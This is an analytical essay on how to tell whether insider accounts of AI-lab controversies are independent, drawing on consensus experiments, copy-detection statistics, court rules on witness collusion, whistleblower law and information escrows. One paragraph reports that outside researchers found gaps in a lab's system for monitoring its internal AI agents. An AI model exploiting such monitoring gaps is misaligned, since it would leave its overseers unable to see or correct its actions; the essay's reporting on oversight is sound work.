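- Did the sources see the event, read about it or hear about it? "Familiar with" could mean any of these.
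- How many sources support this particular claim? The total for the whole article may be much higher.
- Could the same people be behind an earlier story? This is more likely if few people had access to the information or if the same reporter wrote both.
- Which part did the company confirm or deny? A general statement about its commitment to safety does neither.
- What could the sources gain by talking? An employee who wants a model delayed has a reason to describe the tests as alarming, while an executive preparing a share sale has a reason to play them down.
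- Is there a document, or a named person with different interests, that could settle the matter? If so, finding out what it contains or what that person says is more useful than reading another article.
- Does the outlet explain its mistakes? Willison regards detailed retractions as a good sign of a publication's standards.

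## How to find a common origin in the accounts themselves

Readers usually can't question insiders, but they can compare the insiders' accounts. Accounts with a common origin often contain traces of it, such as the same wrong date. Experiments suggest that many people make little use of such clues, even when they notice them.

### How well people judge repeated sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Everyone read one pessimistic article and either one or four optimistic articles. The four optimistic articles either cited four different experts or all cited the same one. Compared with people who read one optimistic article, those whose four articles cited different experts were 15 points more confident of growth on a scale of 0 to 100, and those whose four articles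 cited the same expert were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. People who read the same expert's view four times did well at picking the cited experts from a list, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

The gap was just as small when the texts were student essays (1 point) and when people had to identify the sources before giving an opinion (3 points). In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Among them, four experts raised confidence by 20 points, and one expert quoted four times raised it by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only about 80 people, so they may still have discounted the repetition a little.

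People did much better when the claim was about something a witness could see. In the last experiment, the articles were about a bear at a local high school. Reports from four students raised confidence by 23 points, while one student quoted four times raised it by only 4. Readers are therefore probably more likely to overcount sources for a claim that a lab has become reckless, which resembles the claims about the economy, than for a claim that it skipped a test on a certain day, which resembles the reports of the bear.

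Readers who don't know how four experts reached their conclusions have some reason not to count them as four, since all four may have used the same data. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021), Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested whether this explains why people can find one repeated source as convincing as several separate ones. When the researchers made it clear that the sources had worked separately, people gave them more weight than one repeated source. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes one of the experiments, in which 200 people read posts about opinion polls in an invented country. They were more convinced by several pollsters who had each collected their own data than by one pollster cited by several news outlets.

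The repeated pollster still had some influence. Connor Desai suggests readers may assume that everyone cites the same person because that person is the best qualified. That is sometimes true, but readers should want evidence that those who cited the source had compared it with others.

Repetition also seems to lose its effect eventually. In two experiments with 132 and 146 people, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, 2025) showed participants up to ten social media posts on the same side of a debate about genetically modified crops. For the first four posts, it made little difference whether they cited one expert or several. After that, people's confidence kept rising only when the posts cited new experts. These are averages, and individuals vary a lot. Alister and colleagues (*How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 2025) tested 78 people on 60 claims.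 According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% of those people consistently gave more weight to separate sources.

In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) combined shared background, shared evidence and conferring in one experiment. They asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. An expert called Eric looks at an oil-soaked rag and reports arson. Two more experts are available, Robert, who has read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who hasn't. The researchers varied whether Robert and Jimmy worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence and whether they agreed with him.

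Most participants said they would rather hear from Jimmy, except when both men came from other companies and used other evidence, in which case many thought the two reports equally useful. But once participants had read the reports, Jimmy's changed their minds no more than Robert's. This may be partly because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine that they hadn't. Participants also lost more trust in Jimmy for contradicting Eric than they did in Robert. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the result fits the plane crash example, in which an expert who disagrees after reading a colleague's report deserves more weight.

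### Ignoring a real second witness

People also make the opposite mistake. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) asked 60 people to imagine that petty cash had gone missing at their business and that there was a 50% chance of theft. One employee, Chris, reports 95% of thefts that happen, while another, Alan, reports only 15%. Each has a 10% chance of reporting a theft that didn't happen.

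Chris's report multiplies the odds of theft by 9.5, which raises the probability to 90%. Alan's report multiplies the odds by another 1.5, which raises the probability to 93%. But 34 of the 60 participants did not raise their estimate when Alan backed Chris up. In a 2025 follow-up with the same main title, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch asked another 60 people directly how each extra witness should affect the probability. At each stage, between 37% and 45% said it should stay the same, and up to 10% said it should fall. Only 19 of the 60 gave the right answer every time.

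Some participants may have thought Alan was a bad witness because he misses most thefts, but his likelihood ratio is still above 1. The same can be true of a cautious employee who would rarely speak to a reporter.

A reader who makes both mistakes would give too much weight to ten rewrites of one leak and too little to a new witness who confirms it.

### Who saw it

The most useful check is to list the accounts that make a claim and, for each one, name the person who saw, heard or did the thing in question. Accounts that rely on the same person count as one source for that claim. If an account doesn't identify the person, a reader can weigh the claim twice, once counting the account as a new source and once as a repeat.

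*Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) and a blog post, *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), both reported in November 2025 that Ilya Sutskever had accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever is the source in both articles for the fact that he made the accusation. The source for whether Altman lied is often Mira Murati, because she told Sutskever many of the stories. More articles about the deposition would not add a new source for either claim.

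As in the bank robbery example, accounts can share an informant even if no writer copied another. McGrew criticises the philosopher William Lane Craig for overlooking this when he treats a letter by Paul and the Gospel of Mark as independent evidence that Jesus's tomb was empty. Both writers may have got the story from the same apostles.

### Who could have read whom

Publication dates can rule out copying from a later account, but they can't show that a writer copied an earlier one. Chelsea_Sun's article appeared on 2 November 2025, the blog post on 6 November and *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman in April 2026. The blogger could have used Chelsea_Sun's article, but neither writer could have used the magazine's.

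The relevant date is when a witness first told anyone, which may be long before publication. For example, Murati's written complaints of September 2022 can't have come from the memo Sutskever wrote a year later. Two accounts that appear on the same day may not be independent, because the witnesses may have talked the week before.

Who had access to a document matters as much as the dates. *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever sent his memos to the other directors as disappearing messages. Few people could have copied from them until the lawsuit made their contents public. If an account from 2024 matched the memos closely, its author had probably seen the same events, or talked to one of the directors or to someone who supplied material for the memos.

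### Shared mistakes

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes. Scholars use shared mistakes to work out which surviving manuscripts descend from the same lost copy. Two scribes working from different copies could both write the correct word, but they would seldom make the same unusual mistake.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned a similar idea into a method for detecting copying between websites. Suppose each account gets a detail wrong 20% of the time, each detail has 50 equally likely wrong versions, and a copier copies any given detail 80% of the time.

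If two accounts are separate, both are right 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time. The chance that both contain the same error is 0.2 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.08%, because both have to be wrong and the second has to match the first among the 50 wrong versions.

If one account comes from a copier, the two can match because she copied or because she worked alone and happened to agree. The chances are

both right: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 76.8%

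the same error: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0008 = 16.0%

Agreement on the truth therefore favours copying by only 1.2 to 1 (76.8 to 64), while agreement on the same error favours it by about 200 to 1 (16.0 to 0.08). Differing accounts favour separate work by 5 to 1, because a copier's account can differ only in the 20% of cases where she doesn't copy.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one insider copied another. If the two accounts share three correct details, that rises only to 16%. If they also share a wrong date, it rises to 97%. One shared error outweighs three differences between the accounts, but it would take nine shared correct details to outweigh one difference.

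The figure of 200 depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If the detail is yes-or-no, such as whether the lab ran a test, there is only one wrong answer, and sharing it favours copying by just 4.2 to 1. Shared errors in names, dates, amounts or the order of events are much better evidence because these details can be wrong in many ways. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying if people could easily make it independently. For example, two people who call an executive by her old job title probably both missed the news of her promotion.

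The method is circular, because a reader who wants to detect copying in order to find the truth must already know the truth to recognise an error. Dong and colleagues start from a provisional answer, estimate who copied whom, give copied values less weight, and repeat until the answer stops changing. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sites have copied a third, including its mistakes, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of these, and giving more weight to the more accurate sites corrects the last.

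They also tried the method on 877 online bookshops that listed computer science books and their authors, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote among the shops was right for 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and allowing for each shop's accuracy as well raised it to 87. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were not especially reliable, since a vote among those ten alone was right only 58% of the time.

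A reader can avoid much of the circularity by checking insider accounts against minor facts that records have already settled. For example, a reader can notice that two accounts give the same wrong day for a meeting without knowing why the lab fired someone.

Chelsea_Sun's article contains a mistake of this kind. It puts "persistent pattern of lying" in quotation marks, but the memo's word is "consistent", and both the blog post and *The New Yorker* quote it correctly. The blogger therefore probably got the quotation from a source other than Chelsea_Sun's article, which had come out four days earlier. Chelsea_Sun also wrote that Sutskever "submitted" the memo, as if he had written it for the court case. He had sent it to OpenAI's directors two years before, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows Elon Musk's lawyer questioning him about it.

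If a later article contained both slips, it would very probably derive from Chelsea_Sun or from Chelsea_Sun's source. The shared errors can't show which, because two people who copy from a third also share that person's mistakes. Differences in accuracy sometimes suggest who copied whom. If the passages that two accounts share are much more accurate than the rest of one account, that account is more likely to be the copy.

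### Shared wording and omissions

An unusual phrase works in the same way as an error. All that matters is how likely a separate account would be to contain it. If that chance is p, and a copier keeps the detail with a chance of c, then agreement on it favours copying by

c/p + (1 − c)

With c at 80%, the formula gives the earlier results of 1.2 for the truth and 200 for one of the 50 errors. The other chances in the table are invented.

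| What two accounts have in common | Chance that a separate account would have it | How strongly it favours copying |
|---|---|---|
| The correct version | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| An omission that one writer in ten would make | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| A slip that one writer in twenty would make | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| A phrase that one writer in a hundred would use | 1% | 80 to 1 |
| One of 50 equally likely errors | 0.4% | 200 to 1 |

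Several ordinary slips shared by two accounts can be nearly as strong evidence of copying as one very strange slip. If one writer in twenty would write "persistent" for "consistent", finding that slip in both accounts favours copying by about 16 to 1. If one in ten would wrongly write that Sutskever submitted the memo to the court, sharing that error favours copying by about 8 to 1. Sharing both favours copying by more than 130 to 1, as long as making one slip doesn't make the other more likely.

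Copying is harder to detect when the copier paraphrases. If only one writer in a hundred would use a phrase independently, finding it in two accounts favours copying by 80 to 1 when the copier keeps eight phrases in ten, but by only 11 to 1 when she keeps one in ten.

An omission shared by several accounts can suggest a common origin if most people who knew the facts would have mentioned what is missing. Suppose two engineers describe the meeting at which their lab decided to skip a test, and neither mentions that the chief executive was absent. If nine out of ten people at that meeting would have mentioned it, the omission is some evidence that one engineer relied on the other. But both may instead have left it out because it weakened their case, which people with a common interest can do without talking to each other.

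Shared expressions are weak evidence of a common source if they are common in the field. AI safety researchers often write about "racing" and "cutting corners", so two of them may use these words because of their shared background. A phrase that is rare in general but common among the speakers' colleagues has a high p, which a reader from outside the field can easily set too low.

### Differences between honest accounts

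Two people who saw the same event from different places notice different things. McGrew quotes the eighteenth-century writer William Paley, who thought human testimony usually shows "substantial truth under circumstantial variety". She gives most weight to differences that fit together, which she calls undesigned coincidences.

Suppose one engineer writes that a launch meeting ended at four o'clock, when the chief executive took a phone call and then announced that they would ship that night. Another engineer, in a different building, writes that she lost access to the computers for her safety test at ten past four and never found out why. Neither mentions what the other saw, but the first account explains the second. If the second engineer had invented her story from the first account, she would probably have mentioned the meeting.

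The different descriptions of Sutskever's memo are a small real example. Its opening accusation is a single sentence in the blog post, but a heading followed by a list, with "Lying" as the first item, in *The New Yorker*. Someone who knew the memo only from the blog post would have had no reason to describe a list, so the difference fits the reporters' statement that they read the memos themselves. This makes the quotation more trustworthy but adds no evidence that Altman lied.

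Differences between accounts count for much less if the authors might have made them up. The scholar Michael Licona speculated that Matthew and Luke each added their own details to one early tradition about the birth of Jesus. He thought the facts common to both would still have several independent sources. McGrew answers that they would have only one, the tradition, because the differences would come from the authors' imaginations and not from separate knowledge of the events.

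Copiers can also defeat Dong and colleagues' method by inventing differences. In a simulation, the researchers added groups of dishonest sources that tried to overturn a true value reported by honest ones. Groups that copied everything from one another failed even with 1,000 members, because the method recognised the copying. Groups that copied 80% of their values and chose the rest at random needed about 500 members to succeed, while groups that copied only half needed six.

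Reporters and investigators can therefore learn more from differences they can check. If building records show that the second engineer was at her desk at ten past four, and computing logs show that she lost access then, it doesn't matter that a clever liar could have invented the detail.

### The length of Sutskever's memo

Sometimes a single number shows where a writer got a story. Chelsea_Sun and the blogger both wrote about the deposition, and both describe the memo as 52 pages long. *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* credits the magazine and gives the memo's length as about 70 pages.

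Both numbers may be correct. The 52 pages are the memo about Altman, while IBTimes UK describes the 70 as covering both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The number is still as useful as a shared error for tracing a writer's source, because someone relying on coverage of the deposition would have had no reason to write 70, and someone relying on *The New Yorker* no reason to write 52.

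| Number of pages in a later article | What the number describes | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Sutskever's memo about Altman | Coverage of the deposition, from November 2025 |
| About 70 | The material Sutskever compiled about Altman and Brockman | *The New Yorker*, April 2026 |
| More than 200 | Documents related to another colleague of Altman's | Ronan Farrow's post on X about the investigation, April 2026 |
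| 365 | The transcript of the deposition | Coverage of its release, from November 2025 |

Suppose an article from the summer of 2026 names no source and mentions Sutskever's 70 pages. If 90% of writers who followed *The New Yorker* would give that number, but only 3% of those who followed the deposition coverage, the number favours the magazine as the source by 30 to 1. A reader should then check whether the magazine also made the article's other claims before counting any of them as new evidence. If the article instead said that Sutskever's memo was 200 pages long, its author had probably confused it with the other colleague's documents, and a second article with the same mistake would almost certainly have the same origin.

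The number is evidence only of where the writer got the memo's length. A reporter might take the length from a magazine and still have talked to three former executives about everything else. The number adds little in the case of IBTimes UK, because the article names its source.

A writer who gave the figure of 70 pages in an article from December 2025, before *The New Yorker* had published, would have needed some other source, perhaps someone who had seen all of the material. That would be a good reason to read the rest of the article closely.

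### Few details, edited texts and lawyers' wording

These comparisons need details that appear in more than one account, and insider accounts often share few. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between bookshops that shared at least ten books. That left 2,916 of about 385,000 possible pairs, and they judged 508 of those likely to be dependent. Two resignation posts may have no date, name or number in common. A reader then has to rely on who saw what and who knew whom.

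Accounts with no shared errors may still have a common source, because copies of an accurate account have no mistakes to share. If a careful engineer's colleagues all repeat her story correctly, their accounts will show almost no sign of copying, since each correct detail they share favours copying by only 1.2 to 1.

Editors also remove some of the evidence of a common source. A fact-checker who corrects the same wrong date in two articles has deleted the best sign that both reporters had the same source. House style can create misleading similarities by giving unrelated accounts the same phrases. Early versions of an article, interview recordings and messages written on the day are therefore better for comparison than the final text.

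Lawyers can make separate witnesses sound alike. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, it announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", and *The New Yorker* reported that the directors were following legal advice. If two directors later used those words, it would show that they had approved the same statement, but not whether one had persuaded the other or each had already come to distrust Altman on her own. To find out, a reader would have to ask each director which conversations she had in mind and when she first told someone about them.

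## Procedures that keep accounts separate

A reader who compares finished accounts can find only the surviving traces of a common origin. A court, a regulator or a company's board can do more, because it can control when witnesses speak and who hears them. Criminal courts have long experience with this, mostly from trials where several people accuse one defendant of similar acts.

### Accusers who may have talked

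In *Hoch v The Queen*, a 1988 case in Australia's High Court, three boys accused a recreation officer at their boys' home of sexual offences. Their accounts were strikingly similar, and prosecutors wanted to use each one to support the other two. But two of the boys were brothers, and the third was a friend of one of them. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The operation of s 101* also mentions evidence that the boys disliked the man, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the alleged acts.

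Similar accusations are strong evidence because people seldom invent or imagine the same thing separately, as an English court reasoned in *Regina v Ryder* (1993). If the accusers could have made up the story together, that could also explain the similarity. In a case where the accusers were boys, the High Court therefore ruled that each boy's evidence could count only on the charge that concerned him. According to Hamer's *Submission to Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse* (2016), the judge had to keep the other accusers' evidence from the jury if there was a "reasonable possibility" of joint invention or contamination.

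In *R v H* (1995), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, took a different approach. A man's adopted daughter and stepdaughter had accused him of sexual offences. The stepdaughter at first told the other girl that nothing had happened to her, but later made her own allegations. Both sides accepted that the girls might have colluded. The trial judge let the jury hear everything, but told them that one girl's evidence could support the other's only if they were sure the girls had not made up a false story. The jury convicted, and the Lords unanimously upheld the verdict.

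Under this approach, the judge normally assumes the accounts are true when deciding whether the jury should hear them. The Independent's *Girls' similar evidence could corroborate* (1995) reports that the judge must then tell jurors not to use the accounts against the defendant if no reasonable jury could find them free from collusion. Otherwise the judge must warn jurors about collusion, and they may rely on the similar accounts only if satisfied there was none. Lord Griffiths defended this by saying society would rather trust twelve people from different backgrounds to decide the facts than one professional judge.

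Both courts thought collusion would destroy the value of the agreement between the accounts. They disagreed about who should decide whether collusion had happened and how much doubt should exclude the evidence.

The best argument for the Hoch rule is that jurors may not discount enough. Participants in Yousif and colleagues' experiments barely discounted a repeated expert, though no judge had warned them about repetition. Hamer reports that research for an Australian royal commission on child abuse gave some reassurance about how juries behave. He adds that the mock jurors in those studies knew their verdicts would not imprison or free a real person.

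The Australian Law Reform Commission thought the Hoch rule too strict. The rule makes the judge do the jury's job, usually before any witness has testified. It can also exclude strong evidence that carries little risk of prejudice. Under the copying formula, a second accuser's account keeps some value unless it is certain that she copied the first, but the rule treats it as having none. The rule would also be hardest on accusers who share a home or family, because they nearly always know each other.

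The English rule also has a weakness. The judge starts by assuming that each account is true, which is the point in dispute, and so does not consider whether the witnesses are independent. The Australian barrister Stephen Odgers told Thomson Reuters' *Evidence Reform* that the value of this kind of evidence depends on the witnesses being independent, so a judge should take account of clear evidence that they are not.

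England has since put the assumption of truth into a statute, with an exception for evidence that no court or jury could reasonably believe (*Criminal Justice Act 2003*, section 109). As a safeguard, section 107 requires the judge to order an acquittal, or discharge the jury so that there can be a retrial, if contaminated evidence of a defendant's bad character is so important to the case that a conviction would be unsafe. Evidence is contaminated if an agreement with others, or simply knowing what they allege, has made it false, misleading or "different from what it would otherwise have been".

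That definition covers honest witnesses. In a 2007 English appeal published by The National Archives, one girl had heard about another's experience through a mutual friend, then spent two days persuading that girl to join in a report. The main issue was whether the trial judge had properly warned the jury about innocent contamination, which can happen without anyone agreeing to lie.

New South Wales went further than England in 2020. Its courts had been moving away from the Hoch rule for years, though some judges kept returning to it, as Berman describes in *Killing a zombie*. By 2018 the High Court had left open only the possibility that a judge might consider collusion if the risk was so great that no jury could rationally accept the evidence. The *Evidence Amendment (Tendency and Coincidence) Act 2020* bars judges from considering the possibility of "collusion, concoction or contamination"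 when they assess how strongly such evidence supports the charge. The state's attorney general said the reform would close the "small gap" the High Court had left, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Tendency, coincidence and background evidence*.

The government argued that judges had kept too much evidence from juries. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Landmark child abuse reforms pass parliament* (2020) cites the royal commission's finding that excluding such evidence had led to "unwarranted acquittals". In 40% of the child sexual assault prosecutions that ended in the state's courts between July 2012 and June 2016, the defendant was not convicted of any such offence. That figure can't show how many of those defendants were guilty, but many of the cases were one person's word against another's, so a second accuser could make a great difference.

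Opponents of the ban feared wrongful convictions. When the neighbouring state of Victoria planned to copy it, Liberty Victoria objected in *There is a genuine risk of innocent people being convicted of crimes*. The royal commission accepted that the force of similar accounts is "completely lost" if the witnesses invented them together, but it wanted jurors to decide whether they had. Odgers noted that the Act mentions only the "possibility" of collusion, so a judge may still be able to exclude evidence when collusion is likely.

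A reader of insider accounts doesn't have to admit or exclude them as a court does, and can give a doubtful second account partial weight. But the courts' distinction between an accuser's own charge and other people's accusations is still useful. At the Musk trial, Steven Molo argued from five witnesses, using the same kind of inference as in *Hoch*. Conversations between the five would weaken the pattern he described, but not Mira Murati's testimony about what Sam Altman told her.

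### Why witnesses wait outside

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders say they saw her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately and asks which tree it was. They name different trees, which shows that they are lying. If the second elder had heard the first one's answer, he would have named the same tree.

Courts keep witnesses out of the room while others testify for this reason, and also because honest witnesses may pick up details from one another, as Gabbert's participants did. Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge must exclude witnesses if either side asks, so that they cannot hear the others. DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* (2023) reproduces the wording. The amendments also let judges forbid excluded witnesses to learn about the testimony in other ways, as the lawyers' association AAJ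 told its members.

Such orders are hard to enforce when a trial is widely covered online. An article from IADC, an association of defence lawyers, notes that witnesses could follow the O. J. Simpson trial of 1995 on television and in the papers, but could watch Johnny Depp's recent case against Amber Heard anywhere on their phones. It argues that telling witnesses to ignore what they see online is not enough.

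Rule 615 also exempts parties. Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman were parties to Musk's lawsuit, so an exclusion order could not have kept them out of the courtroom. Altman could therefore cite what Bret Taylor had just told the jury, which an ordinary witness under such an order could not properly have done.

A bigger limitation is that the rule takes effect only at the trial. By May 2026, the witnesses to Altman's removal had had two and a half years to talk to each other and read the press. Pre-trial depositions help a little because they record a witness's account earlier. Ilya Sutskever gave his in October 2025, so lawyers could compare it with his testimony at the trial. But he was already describing events from two years earlier.

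### What whistleblower law means by "independent"

US law uses "independent" in a different sense for insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards to people whose original information leads to a successful case. Its Rule 21F-4 requires this information to come from the person's "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis". The rule defines independent knowledge as facts that do not come from publicly available sources. A person can gain it from experience or from communications with others.

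Knowledge can be independent in the SEC's sense even if it comes entirely from another insider, as long as it doesn't come from the public record. If an engineer tells two colleagues that their lab misled investors about a safety test, all three may have independent knowledge by this definition, though only the engineer witnessed anything.

| How two engineers know about the test | Do both have "independent knowledge" under the SEC's rule? | Are they independent accounts? |
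|---|---|---|
| Both read about it in a newspaper | No | No |
| One was there and told the other | Yes | No |
| Both read the same internal memo | Yes | No, they share the memo |
| One was there and the other checked the computing logs | Yes | Yes, unless they talked |

The rule also favours new information over confirmation. If the SEC already knows about a matter, a later informant counts as an original source only for information that "materially adds" to what it has (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Suppose a second engineer separately checks the logs and reports the same findings as the first. That is the most useful thing she could do for someone trying to find out whether the story is true, but she may have added no new facts and could struggle to qualify for a reward.

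The False Claims Act has a similar test. This law lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. If substantially the same allegations are already public, through the news media or certain federal proceedings and reports, a court must normally dismiss the case unless the government objects or the person suing is an "original source". A person can qualify by telling the government before the allegations become public. Someone who comes forward later needs knowledge that is "independent of and materially adds to" the public allegations, and must give it to the government before suing. Until 2010 the knowledge had to be "direct and independent", but Congress then dropped "direct", which makes it easier for people with second-hand knowledge to qualify.

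These tests exist to decide who deserves a reward or the right to sue. They exclude people who have only read the newspaper, which reduces the risk of circular reporting. They cannot show that an account is true, because a false rumour can count as independent knowledge if no journalist has printed it. A true story can also fail the test if everyone already knows it. So when a lawyer says that a client is an original source, the public learns something about where the information came from, but very little about how many people saw what happened.

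### An information escrow

In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a procedure that could keep accounts separate from the start. A person who suspects wrongdoing deposits an account with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a condition is met, such as a second person making a matching allegation. One of their main examples was sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often bears most of the risk. An escrow lets people come forward together without having to find each other first.

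Dating and sealing each account helps a reader count sources. Nobody can later change an account to fit someone else's, and the second person writes without seeing what the first one wrote.

In an invented case, Ana, an engineer at an AI lab, believes the lab skipped a safety test before a launch on 27 February. On 3 March she deposits an account with an outside law firm, naming the test and saying that she checked the computing logs and has told nobody. The firm does nothing yet. On 20 March Ben, who works on the launch team, deposits his own. He writes that he was in the meeting where a manager cancelled the test, and that he has discussed it with one colleague, who isn't Ana. The firm sees that both accounts describe the same test, checks that Ana and Ben still agree to go ahead, and sends the accounts to the lab's board.

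The board has two dated accounts from people with different evidence, and neither person had seen the other's text. If this lowers the chance that Ben copied Ana from 50% to 10%, the earlier figures for the two engineers imply that his account multiplies the odds by 2.93 instead of 1.5. Ben also named the manager, whom the board can question, and Ana named the logs.

The match's strength as evidence depends on how many people could have deposited an account. Suppose that each person in a position to know decides independently, with a 20% chance of depositing an account if the lab skipped the test and a 2% chance, through some misunderstanding, if the lab ran it. The firm releases the accounts as soon as it has two, and the board learns only that there was a match.

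| People who could deposit an account | Chance of a match if the lab skipped the test | Chance of a match if it did not | How strongly a match favours the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 0.4% | 68 to 1 |
| 20 | 93% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| 50 | over 99% | 26% | 3.8 to 1 |

A match from a team of five is strong evidence, but a team that size would produce one only about a quarter of the time when the lab had skipped the test. With fifty people, a skipped test would almost always produce a match, but there would also be a false match in about one case in four. The firm could require three deposits from a larger group, or tell the board how many people could have used the escrow and how many did.

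If only five people worked on the test, the manager may guess who Ana and Ben are from what they wrote, however carefully the firm removes their names. Some insiders would stay silent for that reason, which would make matches even rarer.

Gossip from before the accounts were deposited is harder to deal with. A date of 3 March proves that Ana wrote her account by then, but she may have heard the story at lunch on 2 March. If Ben heard it at the same lunch, the escrow will hold two accounts of one rumour. The firm can ask everyone how they know and whom they have talked to, as it did here. People may forget a conversation or leave it out. But if two depositors name each other, or the same third person, the board knows that their accounts may share a source.

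The firm also has to decide what counts as a match. If it accepts any two complaints about skipped tests, it may match Ana's account with one about a different test in April, and the board will think one event has two witnesses. If it requires the same date and test name, it may miss the match with Ben's account, because Ben knows the test by its internal nickname. Someone who understands the lab's work can avoid some of these errors, but they would need to read the sealed accounts, and staff would have to trust them.

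Somebody could also abuse the escrow. A manager who suspects that Ana has complained might deposit a fake account to see whether a match comes back. Two friends could also agree to deposit the same false accusation, and the deposit dates would then make it look like two separate accounts.

Waiting for a match is a bad way to handle urgent danger. If only Ana knows about a fault that could cause serious harm next week, her account shouldn't sit in a law firm's files until someone else notices it. An escrow for an AI lab would need to let people release an account at once. It would also need clear permission to receive confidential information, since staff who saw OpenAI dismiss three researchers over how they handled such information could reasonably fear being fired for making a deposit.

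### What boards and regulators have tried at AI labs

After Altman's removal and return, OpenAI's directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the company's summary, the previous board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

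WilmerHale, unlike a newspaper reader, could ask Murati what Jason Kwon had told her, ask Kwon separately, and look for messages from the time. But OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell which claims the lawyers checked or how many separate witnesses supported each one.

The review also drew a complaint that staff had no confidential way to contribute to it. If that is right, the lawyers would have heard mainly from people they approached and people willing to let their employer know they had talked. The timing made this worse, because the review ended two months before OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms. A confidential inbox would have been a simple way to reach people outside the group of executives and directors who had already heard each other's stories.

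Regulators can compel people to testify. In October 2026 Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Federal law requires FTC investigators to take such testimony in private, with only the witness, the witness's lawyer, the officials and a stenographer present, so one executive can't listen to another's testimony and adjust her own. Compelled testimony also reduces self-selection, because the agency chooses the witnesses and can include people who would never volunteer.

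Colleagues can still prepare together, and the same lawyers may advise several of them, which can produce shared wording like the wording lawyers gave OpenAI's board in 2023. Executives are also a narrow group with similar interests. If the FTC questions five of them and no engineers, it may get five accounts of the company's policy and none of what the computing logs recorded. The public can't use the testimony to check anyone's account until the FTC publishes some of it.

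An outside assessor with its own access can rely less on insiders' accounts. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents, after two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks. On that subject, their findings add more than another worried employee's account would, because they tested the system themselves. They worked together, so their findings count as one investigation. They also depended on OpenAI for access, and METR has close ties to some of the company's critics, as its hiring of Ryan Greenblatt shows. Another assessor could reduce both concerns by repeating the tests.

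In late 2026, staff who want to report something on their own have a few legal channels. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to keep whoever makes a report informed about the investigation. Employees can use the channel without first looking for allies, so they should confer less before reporting. For staff in Europe, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, which lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who someone is.

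The SEC accepts reports of possible securities law violations, which could include misleading investors about safety. Its Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff about such a violation. A company therefore can't lawfully use a confidentiality agreement to ensure the agency hears only from executives.

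Anonymity makes reports harder to count, however, because one engineer could send five messages. The people who run a channel can give each person a private code to use for every message, though a determined person could still ask for several codes. They could also ask each person how they know and whom they have told, as Ana and Ben were asked, and record the answers and the date before anyone at the company replies.

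## A worked assessment of the departures of autumn 2026

No procedure kept the insider accounts of autumn 2026 independent of one another. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks later and wrote in *The Atlantic* that he agreed with "other recently departed staff" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He had plainly heard other critics before he published, so readers have to decide how much his account adds to theirs.

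### What the two men said

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his resignation thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but felt they had to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

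His interviews were milder. He told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article To Vima also ran, that Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest. But he said no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at many tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* reports that he told CNN today's models are not clever enough to wipe out humanity. He was afraid of models that improve themselves.

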